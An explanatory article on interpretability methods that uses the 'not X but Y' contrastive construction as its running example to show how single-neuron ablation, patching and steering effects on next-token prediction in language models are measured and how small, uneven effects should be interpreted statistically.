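# What a Single Neuron's Effect on Prediction Shows About a Grammatical Construction in Language Models

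## What are a neuron, a construction and a next-token prediction?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how such networks arrive at their output, often examine the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, one at a time. In a typical finding, switching off one neuron out of many thousands makes words that belong to a grammatical pattern, such as "not X but Y", slightly less probable. What researchers can conclude from this depends on what a neuron computes, what linguists mean by a grammatical pattern, and what a change in probability indicates.

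### From text to probabilities

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes this process as reading and writing. A component reads by comparing the current vector with a direction stored in its weights, and writes by adding a vector of its own.

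Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. This is how the vector at "violin" in "She plays not the violin" can carry the information that "not" came earlier. The MLP works on each position separately, and the neurons are its units.

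After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

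### Logits, log-odds and nats

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits affect them. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), similarly compares a token of probability p with all other tokens combined. Most studies of prediction use the log-probability, ln p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a drop of 0.1 nats in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 0.90.

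If a model gives "but" a probability of 0.20, the log-probability is −1.61 nats and the log-odds are −1.39. If the logit of "but" is then lowered by 0.1 and every other logit stays the same, the log-odds fall by exactly 0.1. The probability falls to 0.184, and the log-probability falls by only 0.08 nats because the total in the softmax also shrinks a little. If "but" had started at 0.90, the same change to its logit would have lowered its log-probability by about 0.01 nats. Measured in log-probability, the same change therefore looks about eight times larger in the first case, because the model was less sure of the word to begin with.

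### What a neuron computes

In older transformers a neuron has two weight vectors, one for input and one for output. Write x for the residual stream at the current position, after the model has rescaled it to a standard size. Then

activation = f(w_in · x)

output = activation × w_out

The dot product w_in · x is large when x points in the direction of w_in. The function f is a simple nonlinear function. ReLU, the oldest common choice, passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron affects the rest of the network only by adding w_out, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. If w_out lines up with the unembedding weights for "but", a positive activation raises the logit of "but" directly. The added vector may also change what later layers do.

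Recent models mostly use gated neurons. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP layers, names the variant called SwiGLU as the most widely adopted, with Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral among its users. A gated neuron has a third weight vector, the gate:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

output = activation × w_out

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z it is nearly z. As z falls below zero, it dips to about −0.28 and then returns towards zero. The gate thus roughly determines whether the neuron is on, and when it is on, the activation has the same sign as the other factor, w_in · x. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the input's is 2, the activation is 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times w_out to the stream. If the input's dot product is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount, suppressing whatever it promoted before.

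These two sides of a neuron are its poles, and they may have different functions. When the activation is large, Swish is close to a straight line, so the neuron approximately computes the product of two dot products. This product is strongly positive when x lines up with the sum of the two reading vectors and strongly negative when x lines up with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are nearly perpendicular, so they count every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. The texts that produce large positive activations may have nothing in common with those that produce large negative ones.

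Gerstner and Schütze describe a late-layer neuron in OLMo-7B whose positive and negative activations both affect the word "when". Where words to do with time are already likely, its activation is negative and it raises the probability of "when". Where they are unlikely, its activation is positive and it lowers that probability further. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a gated neuron whose positive and negative activations are much less closely related. Its highest positive activations, around 2.8, occur on program code with minus signs and on formal text about positive and negative quantities. Its strongest negative activation, −4.5, occurs on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city". A researcher who looked only at the top positive examples would conclude that this neuron responds to arithmetic signs and miss its stronger response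 to a turn of phrase.

Researchers commonly list only a neuron's top positive examples. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) traces this habit to ReLU networks, in which negative values were inactive. Smooth functions such as Swish also give a small output for negative inputs, so even a slightly closed gate can matter because it flips the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that strengthens "again" in this way. A neuron may be informative on both its positive and negative sides, but this is not a general rule and has to be checked for each neuron. In many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined by hand, one side reached far larger values than the other, and the larger side was often easier to interpret.

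### Constructions and construction families

Construction Grammar is a group of linguistic theories that treat knowledge of a language as knowledge of many learned patterns. *Constructionist approaches* (Goldberg, 2015) defines constructions as conventional, learned pairings of form and function, at any level of complexity. The word "banana" is a construction, and so is "the Xer, the Yer", as in "The more you think about it, the less you understand". The double-object pattern in "He gave her a fish taco" is also a construction, with a meaning of its own even though it contains no fixed words. When experimenters asked people what the invented verb in "She mooped him something" meant, 60% answered "give", and the others also chose meanings that involved some kind of transfer.

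The definition of a construction has changed over time. *Is construction grammar cognitive?* (Silvennoinen, 2023) recounts an influential version from 2006, in which a pattern counts as a construction if something about its form or function is peculiar to it, or if it is frequent enough for speakers to store it anyway. More recently, Goldberg's *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* describes a construction as a cluster of imperfect memory traces that overlap in form, function and context. On this view, a construction does not exist apart from its instances, and there is no reason to expect a brain or a network to store each construction in a single place.

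A construction family is a set of constructions that share something of both form and meaning. The running example here is the contrastive family, in which a speaker sets aside or plays down one alternative in favour of another. Researchers now study this family in its own right because chatbots use it so often. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as a human comparison set, although the humans were answering different prompts. The examples below are five English members of the family. Their counts come from about three million words of British newspapers, which Silvennoinen, in *Not only apples but also oranges*, searched for negative words before sorting the results by hand.

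| Member | Example | Word that completes or signals the pattern | Newspaper uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| not X but Y | She plays not the violin but the viola. | "but" | 402 |
| not only X but also Y | She plays not only the violin but also the viola. | "but", then "also" | 568 (all forms with "only", "just" and the like) |
| it's not X, it's Y | It's not a violin, it's a viola. | the second "it's" | 536 (all pairs of full clauses in this order) |
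| not so much X as Y | She is not so much a violinist as a composer. | "as" | 60 (including a variant with "but") |
| X, not Y | She plays the viola, not the violin. | "not" | 323 |

The meanings differ a little. "Not X but Y" rejects X outright, "not only X but also Y" accepts X but denies that X is all there is, and "not so much X as Y" gives X less weight than Y. The differences in form matter more for a study of prediction. The word to predict is "but" in only two of the five members in the table. In "X, not Y", the model has to predict "not", which is the cue in the other four. An experiment that measures the probability of "but" therefore covers only two of the five members.

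It is unclear whether the family is a unit for anyone except linguists. In *Constructional schemas in variation*, Silvennoinen distinguishes six general patterns and three types of meaning, which make eighteen possible combinations, and doubts that every speaker stores all of them. Most English speakers have probably memorized "shaken, not stirred" as a fixed phrase, but they don't necessarily draw on a more general pattern when they use it. A language model may likewise produce the phrase without drawing on a general pattern.

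Not every sentence with "not" followed by "but" is an example of the construction. In "I'm not sure, but I'll go", nothing replaces "sure". Silvennoinen's test is that both parts must be alternatives for the same slot. "The violin" and "the viola" are alternative things to play, but "sure" and "I'll go" do not answer the same question. The "but" in "but I'll go" marks a clash with expectation, a use linguists call adversative. English uses "but" for both correction and this adversative meaning. Mandarin has a connective, *ershi*, that is specific to correction, as Peng and colleagues note from earlier linguistic work.

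Searching for a string of words to collect test sentences also returns lookalikes, which match the string but don't use the construction. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, searched research papers for contrastive patterns and checked samples of 20 matches by hand. For "not X but Y", 65% of the sampled matches were genuine in papers from 2019 and 95% in papers from 2026. For "X, not Y", the figures were 35% and 75%. The false matches came largely from a "but" that joined two clauses or a "not" that happened to follow a comma. A neuron tested on unchecked matches could seem to respond to the construction when it responds to any "but" after a negation.

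Language models can often tell such pairs apart. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) compared sentences like "It was so big that it fell over" with sentences like "I was so certain that I saw you". The two look alike, but only the first kind needs its "so" to be grammatical. They blanked out "so" and measured the probability each model gave it. For RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, this probability alone separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with a score of 99.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The test measured only the model's output, so it doesn't show which parts of the model, or how many, distinguish the two kinds.

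### Two claims about one neuron

A researcher who has found a neuron with an effect on "but" may be tempted by either of two statements:

- This neuron changes the prediction of a word in the construction.
- This neuron is how the model produces the construction.

To establish the first claim, it is enough to show that changing the neuron's activation on a given text changes the word's probability. Ablation, for example, replaces the activation with zero or an average. The second claim is much stronger. It implies that the neuron's activity is tied to the construction rather than to one of its words, and that this also holds for the related constructions the claim is meant to cover. It also implies that when the model writes freely, the pattern appears because of this neuron and would mostly not appear without it.

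The first claim can be true while the second is false. For example, a neuron might raise the logit of "but" after any phrase containing a negation. Switching it off would make "but" less likely after "She plays not the violin", as the first claim says. It would do the same after "I'm not sure,", where there is no contrastive construction to produce, and it might not affect "It's not a violin, it's a viola".

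## How is one neuron's effect on the next token measured?

A researcher can calculate a neuron's direct effect on a word from the neuron's weights and current activation. They can measure its total effect by running the model twice, changing the neuron's activation the second time, and comparing the word's probabilities. The two effects are nearly equal for many neurons in a model's last layer, but for some, almost all of the effect is indirect.

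### The direct effect

A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix, so the neuron's own share of the logit of token t is

direct effect on t = activation × (w_out · u_t)

where u_t is the unembedding vector of t. Suppose that after "She plays not the violin" a neuron has an activation of 3, and that the dot product of w_out with the vector for "but" is 0.1. The neuron adds 0.3 to the logit of "but". If "but" would have had a probability of 0.20 without the neuron, its odds were 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An extra 0.3 logits multiplies the odds by e^0.3, about 1.35, which gives odds of 0.337 and a probability of about 0.25.

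This calculation assumes that the other logits stay the same, but they usually change at least slightly, because w_out usually has a nonzero dot product with the other tokens' vectors. If the neuron also adds 0.3 to the logit of a rival token whose probability started at 0.60, the probability of "but" rises only to 0.21. Researchers therefore often report the effect on the difference between two logits, such as those of "but" and "and", because any amount the neuron adds to both cancels out.

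The formula also leaves out the final normalisation. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The neuron's contribution is divided by the same number, so the 0.1 in the example has to be the dot product after rescaling. The usual shortcut, direct logit attribution, takes the divisor from the normal run and treats it as fixed. This is an approximation, because the neuron's output affects the divisor, and removing the neuron would slightly change every logit.

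*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error of this shortcut for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. It calculated each head's exact effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences, the shortcut missed the exact figure by 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error vanished in a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The shortcut may be more accurate for single neurons than for whole heads. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 random neurons from the same model's last layer and found no significant difference between their effects with the divisor fixed and with it free to change.

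### The total effect

The total effect compares two complete runs on the same text:

total effect on t = log p(t) in the normal run − log p(t) with the neuron's activation replaced

A positive value means that the neuron was raising the probability of t. In the example, an activation of zero takes "but" from 0.25 back to 0.20, so the total effect is 0.23 nats, provided that nothing else in the model reacts. Usually something does. Every later layer reads the altered residual stream, and a neuron early in the model may have no direct effect on "but" and still raise its probability by activating later neurons that do. In the last layer there are no later neurons, and the two effects can differ only through the normalisation. (Terminology varies here. Baroni and colleagues count the change in the divisor as part of the direct effect, while Stolfo and colleagues count it as indirect.)

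Researchers use path patching to find out which route an effect takes. They pass a change to one chosen later component and give the others their normal input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two cases that path patching can distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may act directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. An ordinary replacement of A gives the same result in both cases.

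The measured effect also depends on how researchers average the total effect over many texts. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. This is a sensible measure of how much a neuron matters, but a neuron that raises the probability of "but" in half the texts and lowers it in the other half scores as high as one that always raises it. A signed average would be near zero for the first neuron.

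### Choosing a replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives a definition that covers all the methods below: run the model normally up to some component, set the component to a chosen value, and let the rest of the model compute from there. The methods differ in which value they use. The table continues the example, in which the normal activation is 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit of "but". The replacement values other than zero are invented.

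| Method | New activation | Direct change for "but" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.3 logits | What does the neuron's output add, compared with no output? |
| Mean ablation | its average over a set of texts, say 1 | −0.2 | What does its response to this text add to its usual output? |
| Resample ablation | its value in a randomly drawn text, say 2 | −0.1 | How far does the prediction depend on its having this text's value and not another's? |
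| Activation patching | its value in a matched text, say 0.5 | −0.25 | Does it carry the difference between the two texts? |
| Steering | a value the researcher picks, say 15 | +1.2 | What happens to the output if the neuron is pushed? |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an old objection that the zero point is arbitrary. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros typically put a network in a state unlike any it met in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from losing the neuron. This objection is weaker for an MLP neuron whose activation is close to zero on most text, because the network often met that value in training.

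Mean ablation removes only the part of a neuron's activation that varies across the reference texts, so the choice of texts matters. If a researcher averages the activation over sentences that all contain "not X but Y", the average includes the neuron's response to the construction, and the ablation leaves most of that response in place. Using an average over general text would remove it. Mean ablation also turns the neuron slightly on in sentences where it was off.

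Resample ablation tries many replacement values for the neuron's activation and averages their effects, whereas mean ablation averages the activations first and measures one effect. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0 in half of the reference texts and 6 in the other half. The mean is 3, the same as its value in the example, so mean ablation changes nothing. Resampling gives a total effect of +0.23 nats when it draws a 0 and −0.22 nats when it draws a 6. The neuron clearly affects the prediction, but this is visible only in the individual effects because their signed average is close to zero.

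Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods on several models. When they ablated a random half of the units in Mistral 7B's attention layers, the model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with values taken from random or machine-generated text. They explain the loss as the sum of the information the units no longer supply and the noise an unusual value adds. Their units were not MLP neurons and they ablated thousands at once, so the results are weak evidence about the size of any single neuron's effect. But they do show that the replacement value alone can determine whether damage looks moderate or severe. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, notes that researchers often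 leave this choice implicit, along with the choice of metric and reference texts.

### Activation patching

Ablation tests whether a neuron matters for a text, but not why. The neuron may matter because the text is English, because a noun phrase has just ended, or because a "not" came earlier. Activation patching isolates one of these reasons. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in a single respect and copies the neuron's activation from one run into the other. For the contrastive family, a suitable pair would be "She plays not the violin", where the expected next word is "but", and "She plays both the violin", where it is "and". A neuron that responds only to the end of a noun phrase has about the same activation in both, so copying it has almost no effect.

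The activation can be copied in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. In noising, the researcher copies the activation from the "both" run into the "not" run and checks whether "but" becomes less likely, which tests whether the neuron's normal value is necessary. In denoising, the researcher copies it from the "not" run into the "both" run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore "but". Noising one neuron has no effect if another is enough to produce "but" on its own, and denoising one has no effect if the model needs both. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss a neuron that matters. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, uses noising by default and suggests zero ablation where no matched pair of texts exists.

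Sufficiency is easy to overrate because a late neuron can be enough to restore a prediction even when most of the computation happens before it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", although the circuit can't work without the head, because the copied activation already contains the result of the head's computation.

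Researchers usually express the result as the share of a logit difference that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "but" minus the logit of "and" is 2 in the "not" run (clean) and −3 in the "both" run (corrupted). If denoising the example neuron raises its activation from 0.5 to 3, and the neuron adds nothing to the logit of "and", the difference moves from −3 to −2.75. The neuron has recovered 0.25 of the 5-point gap between the runs, or 5%.

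Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics, partly because a component that adds 2 logits may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can give a false positive when a patch simply damages the model. Damage tends to flatten the distribution, which lowers the probability of the top token most, and in the corrupted run that token is the wrong answer. They advise checking each token's log-probability separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the text could lead to different interpretations.

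### Steering

In steering, the researcher sets a neuron's activation to a chosen value, adds a constant to it or multiplies it, often while the model generates text. If the example neuron's activation is raised from 3 to 15, its direct contribution to "but" grows from 0.3 to 1.5 logits, and the probability of "but" rises from 0.25 to 0.53. Without steering, the neuron accounted for about five percentage points of that probability. A large steering effect therefore shows that the neuron can influence the word, but it is poor evidence of how much the neuron contributes in normal use, especially if its activation never reaches 15 on ordinary text.

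Forcing a neuron to activate may also affect the prediction through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* recounts a similar finding for patching. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace of the activations can change behaviour through a dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature.

### An early case: the " an" neuron

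One of the first neurons that researchers tied to a single function word was in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, credit Joseph Miller and Clement Neo with isolating it in 2023. They had started at a 48-hour hackathon by asking how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" before it has written the noun.

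Miller and Neo first needed a text on which the model favoured " an" (the token includes the space before it). This was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Large, a prompt that mentioned an apple and ended in "picked" gave " an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", the model favoured " a". They applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. Over the first thirty or so layers, the prediction shifted towards " a", the more common word. After the MLP in layer 31, near the end of the model, it shifted sharply towards " an".

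Miller and Neo then patched in the denoising direction, copying activations from the apple run into the lemon run. Copying the whole output of that MLP recovered 49% of the logit difference between " an" and " a", and copying only neuron 892 from the same layer recovered 50%. The rest of the layer, taken as a whole, therefore contributed nothing to the choice on this prompt. Miller and Neo weren't sure why patching recovered only half of the difference, but they suggested that a later layer in the lemon run might still have been pushing towards " a".

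The neuron's output weights were consistent with this result. Their dot product with the vector for " an" was higher than with any other token's vector, and higher than any other neuron's dot product with " an". The neuron also had high dot products with variants such as "An" and "an" without the space, and some other neurons had high dot products with " an". The neuron appears to do little more than add the vector for " an" to the residual stream.

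To test whether the link held beyond the apple prompt, Miller and Neo ran about ten million tokens of varied text through the model, grouped positions by the neuron's activation, and counted how often " an" was the top prediction. The share rose somewhat noisily with activation, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. But " an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times in a corpus where it occurred 12,000 times, so this evidence mainly concerns the minority of cases in which the model was already fairly sure. The evidence is also only correlational. A similar search for a " though" neuron found one that also promoted " however".

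Miller and Neo conceded that patching could show the neuron's importance only for the prompt they had tested, which was why they had also looked at the weights and the corpus. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching in general. When a reader asked Miller and Neo why they had picked "a" and "an", they answered that there was no particular reason. They also acknowledged that they still had no full answer to their original question.

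Neo and colleagues later collected more of these next-token neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of small models, and looked for the attention heads that activate them. Some heads do so only in certain phrases. For example, one head activates an "as" neuron in "as early as" but not in "such as". In GPT-2 Medium, one head activates a "but" neuron in "no choice but to" and "no option but to". These phrases fall outside the contrastive family, although they contain a negative word and "but".

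The evidence for these phrase-specific heads is modest. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head is active, and Neo and colleagues tested whether the description predicted the head's activity on new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where 0.5 is roughly chance, although some heads scored much higher. Removing a head lowered the predicted token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, but the drop was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads or backup heads may have made up for the loss.

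In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) returned to "a" and "an" using Qwen-3, a newer family of models. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" because the likely noun is "accountant". They examined the units of transcoders, called features. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP, and its features are active less often than neurons and are easier to interpret. In the models they studied, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. These features made "an" more likely, partly by activating other features that promote "a" or "an".

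Hanna and Ameisen tested this by ablation and steering. On prompts that the models got right, they set the noun features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell where "an" was correct. On prompts that the models got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Where "a" was correct, neither change made much difference, which suggests that the models use the noun mainly to overcome a preference for the more common word. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the results were much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt predictions as often as it helped. These results come from another family of models, so they don't establish how GPT-2 works. But they make it likely that a neuron like number 892 acts at the end of the process, after earlier components have largely determined which article fits.

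### A contrasting case: entropy neurons

The " an" neuron favours one recognisable word, but Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons that influence the prediction while hardly favouring any word. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer whose unusually large output weights had almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Training penalises large weights, so it should have shrunk these if they were useless. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons and suggested that they regulate the entropy of the output. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

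Stolfo and colleagues worked out how entropy neurons affect the logits. GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no influence on those logits. Entropy neurons write nearly all of their output into these directions, so their direct effect on every token is close to zero. However, their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

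Suppose, for example, that only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2 for "but", 1 for "and" and 0 for "or". Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an entropy neuron makes the divisor 1.5 times as large, the logits become 1.33, 0.67 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. "But" is still the most likely token, but its log-probability has fallen by 0.17 nats, while that of "or" has risen by 0.50. If "but" had been the unlikely token, the same neuron would have raised its probability. A researcher who measured only the total effect on "but" would see it change size and sign from sentence to sentence, and could mistake this for sensitivity to the construction. Even the logit difference between "but" and "and" falls, from 1 to 0.67.

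The remedy is to measure the effect twice, once normally and once with the divisor held at its original value. Stolfo and colleagues did this for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, using mean ablation on 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, leaving only a small fraction for some neurons. They also found entropy neurons in other models, up to LLaMA2 7B, where ablating them changed the entropy but seldom the top prediction.

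These neurons seem to protect against confident errors. One of them, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, makes the model's correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a text repeats itself and the model becomes very sure of the next token. Holding the neuron at its earlier average activation during a repetition cut the entropy of the model's next-token predictions by up to 70%.

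The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Since "but" is very common, such a neuron would change the probability of "but" whether or not the text was drawing a contrast. Unlike an entropy neuron, it acts on the logits directly, so holding the divisor fixed would not reveal it. A researcher would have to check whether the probabilities of other common words change in the same way.

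Later studies have confirmed this mechanism, with qualifications. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the loss rose. The same ablation had no effect in their copy without LayerNorm, as the explanation predicts, but ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened these neurons in a control model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the extra training that turns them into assistants, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

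*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect which word the model picks. The researchers gave models a false statement and then repeated its beginning, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". When they set 12 entropy neurons to their average values, Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, switched from "English" to "Japanese". Such switches were rare: among prompts that the model had first answered from its own knowledge, 0.4% changed to the false answer, against 0.2% when the researchers ablated random neurons. Among prompts where it had first given some third answer, 2.5% changed, against 0.3%. The models always chose the most probable token, and shrinking all the logits together should leave that token in first place. The switches therefore suggest that at least some of these neurons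 also have a slight effect on particular words.

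## What does a small and uneven effect show?

Suppose a researcher ablates one neuron and measures how far the log-probability drops for the key word, which is the word that completes or signals the pattern. The researcher uses 100 sentences for each of the five members of the contrastive family. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Member | Key word | Average cost of ablation (nats) | Probability multiplied by |
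|---|---|---|---|
| not X but Y | "but" | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| not only X but also Y | "but" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| it's not X, it's Y | the second "it's" | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| not so much X as Y | "as" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| X, not Y | "not" | −0.04 | 1.04 |

Removing the neuron lowers the log-probability of the key words by a mean of 0.066 nats, which makes them about 6% less likely. This mean gives a poor idea of the results because "Not X but Y" accounts for 0.30 of the total of 0.33 nats. The mean for the other four forms is less than 0.01, and for "X, not Y" the key word becomes more likely without the neuron.

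The mean also depends on how often each member occurs in the test. The mean of 0.066 weights all five equally. Weighting them by their frequency in Silvennoinen's newspaper sample would give 0.078, and a text in which every contrast took the form "X, not Y" would give −0.04. The family has no natural mix of members, so no single average is correct.

### Which claims the numbers support

The results support the claim that the neuron raises the probability of "but" in sentences like the "not X but Y" ones tested. How much more they support depends on the noise. If the effect varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the average over 100 sentences has a standard error of 0.02. The 0.30 is then 15 standard errors from zero, while the 0.02 is one. The −0.04 is two standard errors from zero, but five tests have about a one in five chance of producing at least one result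 that far out even if the neuron has no effect.

Showing that the effect differs between two members requires testing the difference directly, because one effect can be statistically significant and the other not even when the two are nearly equal. Here the difference between the first two members is 0.25 nats, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the unevenness is real.

The claim that the neuron affects the family in general is much harder to support. Testing more sentences makes each of the five figures more precise but doesn't add members of the family. For a conclusion about untested members, such as "less X than Y", the researcher has only five data points. Treating them as a random sample of the family gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean effect of −0.10 to 0.23 nats, which includes zero.

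### How a neuron for one word could produce these numbers

Even the unevenness may have little to do with contrast. A neuron that added 0.38 to the logit of "but" in every sentence, and did nothing else, would also have an uneven effect. After "She plays not the violin", where "but" has a probability of 0.25, removing the neuron would lower the log-probability of "but" by 0.30 nats. After "She plays not only the violin", the model gives "but" a much higher probability. If that probability is 0.89, removing the neuron would lower the log-probability by only 0.05 nats.

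The negative figure has a similar explanation. After "She plays the viola,", either "but" or "not" can come next. If "but" has a probability of 0.12 with the neuron in place, removing the neuron lowers it to 0.09 and raises the log-probability of "not" by 0.04 nats. In "not so much X as Y", "but" is very unlikely where "as" should come, so removing the neuron changes almost nothing. Only the 0.02 for "it's not X, it's Y" doesn't fit this explanation, and with a standard error of 0.02 it may be due to chance.

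A neuron that promotes a single word could therefore produce nearly all the results in the table. The researcher could check for this by also reporting the change in the log-odds of "but". For this imaginary neuron, that change would be 0.38 in both of the first two rows, although the increases in loss, in nats, differ by a factor of six.

### Averaging over opposite signs

The figure for each member is also an average and may hide variation among its sentences. If the loss rises by 3 nats on ten of the "not X but Y" sentences and doesn't change on the other ninety, the average is still 0.30. The neuron might then respond to something that only those ten sentences share, such as a particular verb. Increases in loss on some sentences and decreases on others can also cancel out.

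In the newsletter article *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell reports a mild case of a small and uneven effect from patching a cluster of eight learned features. The effect averaged −0.003 over 15 chunks of text but reached 0.191 on one of them. Blackwell calls that peak borderline and warns that the sample is small.

Averaging absolute changes, as Stolfo and colleagues did, keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but noise no longer cancels either. If the changes are only noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, their average absolute size is about 0.16 nats. It's safer to report the signed mean, the spread and the share of sentences on which the change is positive.

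### Picking one neuron out of hundreds of thousands

A researcher who reports on one neuron has often searched a whole model to find it. The model in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), for example, has 458,752 neurons. Suppose that none of them had any average effect on "but", and that the researcher measured each with a standard error of 0.02 nats. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best neuron would still appear to have an effect of about 0.09 nats, and about 23,000 neurons would pass a test at the usual 5% level. To allow for the size of the search, the researcher would have to require an effect of about 0.10 nats. The effect of 0.30 nats in the example would pass, but an effect of 0.05 would not.

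This calculation is only a rough guide. Many neurons hardly change any prediction, so their measurements are less noisy than assumed in the example. But a few neurons have very large effects on a few sentences, which can make extreme averages more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

A search also exaggerates effects that are real. A neuron is more likely to rank first if chance has raised its score, so the top score is usually too high. If 100 neurons each had a true effect of 0.20 nats, the best of them would score about 0.25, then about 0.20 on new sentences. If the researcher searched only on "not X but Y", the search inflates the score for that member but not for the other four, which can make the effect look more uneven than it is.

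Striking effects are also fairly common when researchers steer neurons instead of removing them. The Neuron Persona Library, a website, shows how a model answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was steered up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about one in 26, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Because so many neurons have this effect, it is much less plausible that any one of them has a special role in the model's identity, as a researcher who had found only that one might think.

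Searching over grammatical patterns has the same effect as searching over neurons. The reader who asked Miller and Neo about their choice of "a" and "an" suspected such a search, but they replied that this pattern was the first thing they had investigated.

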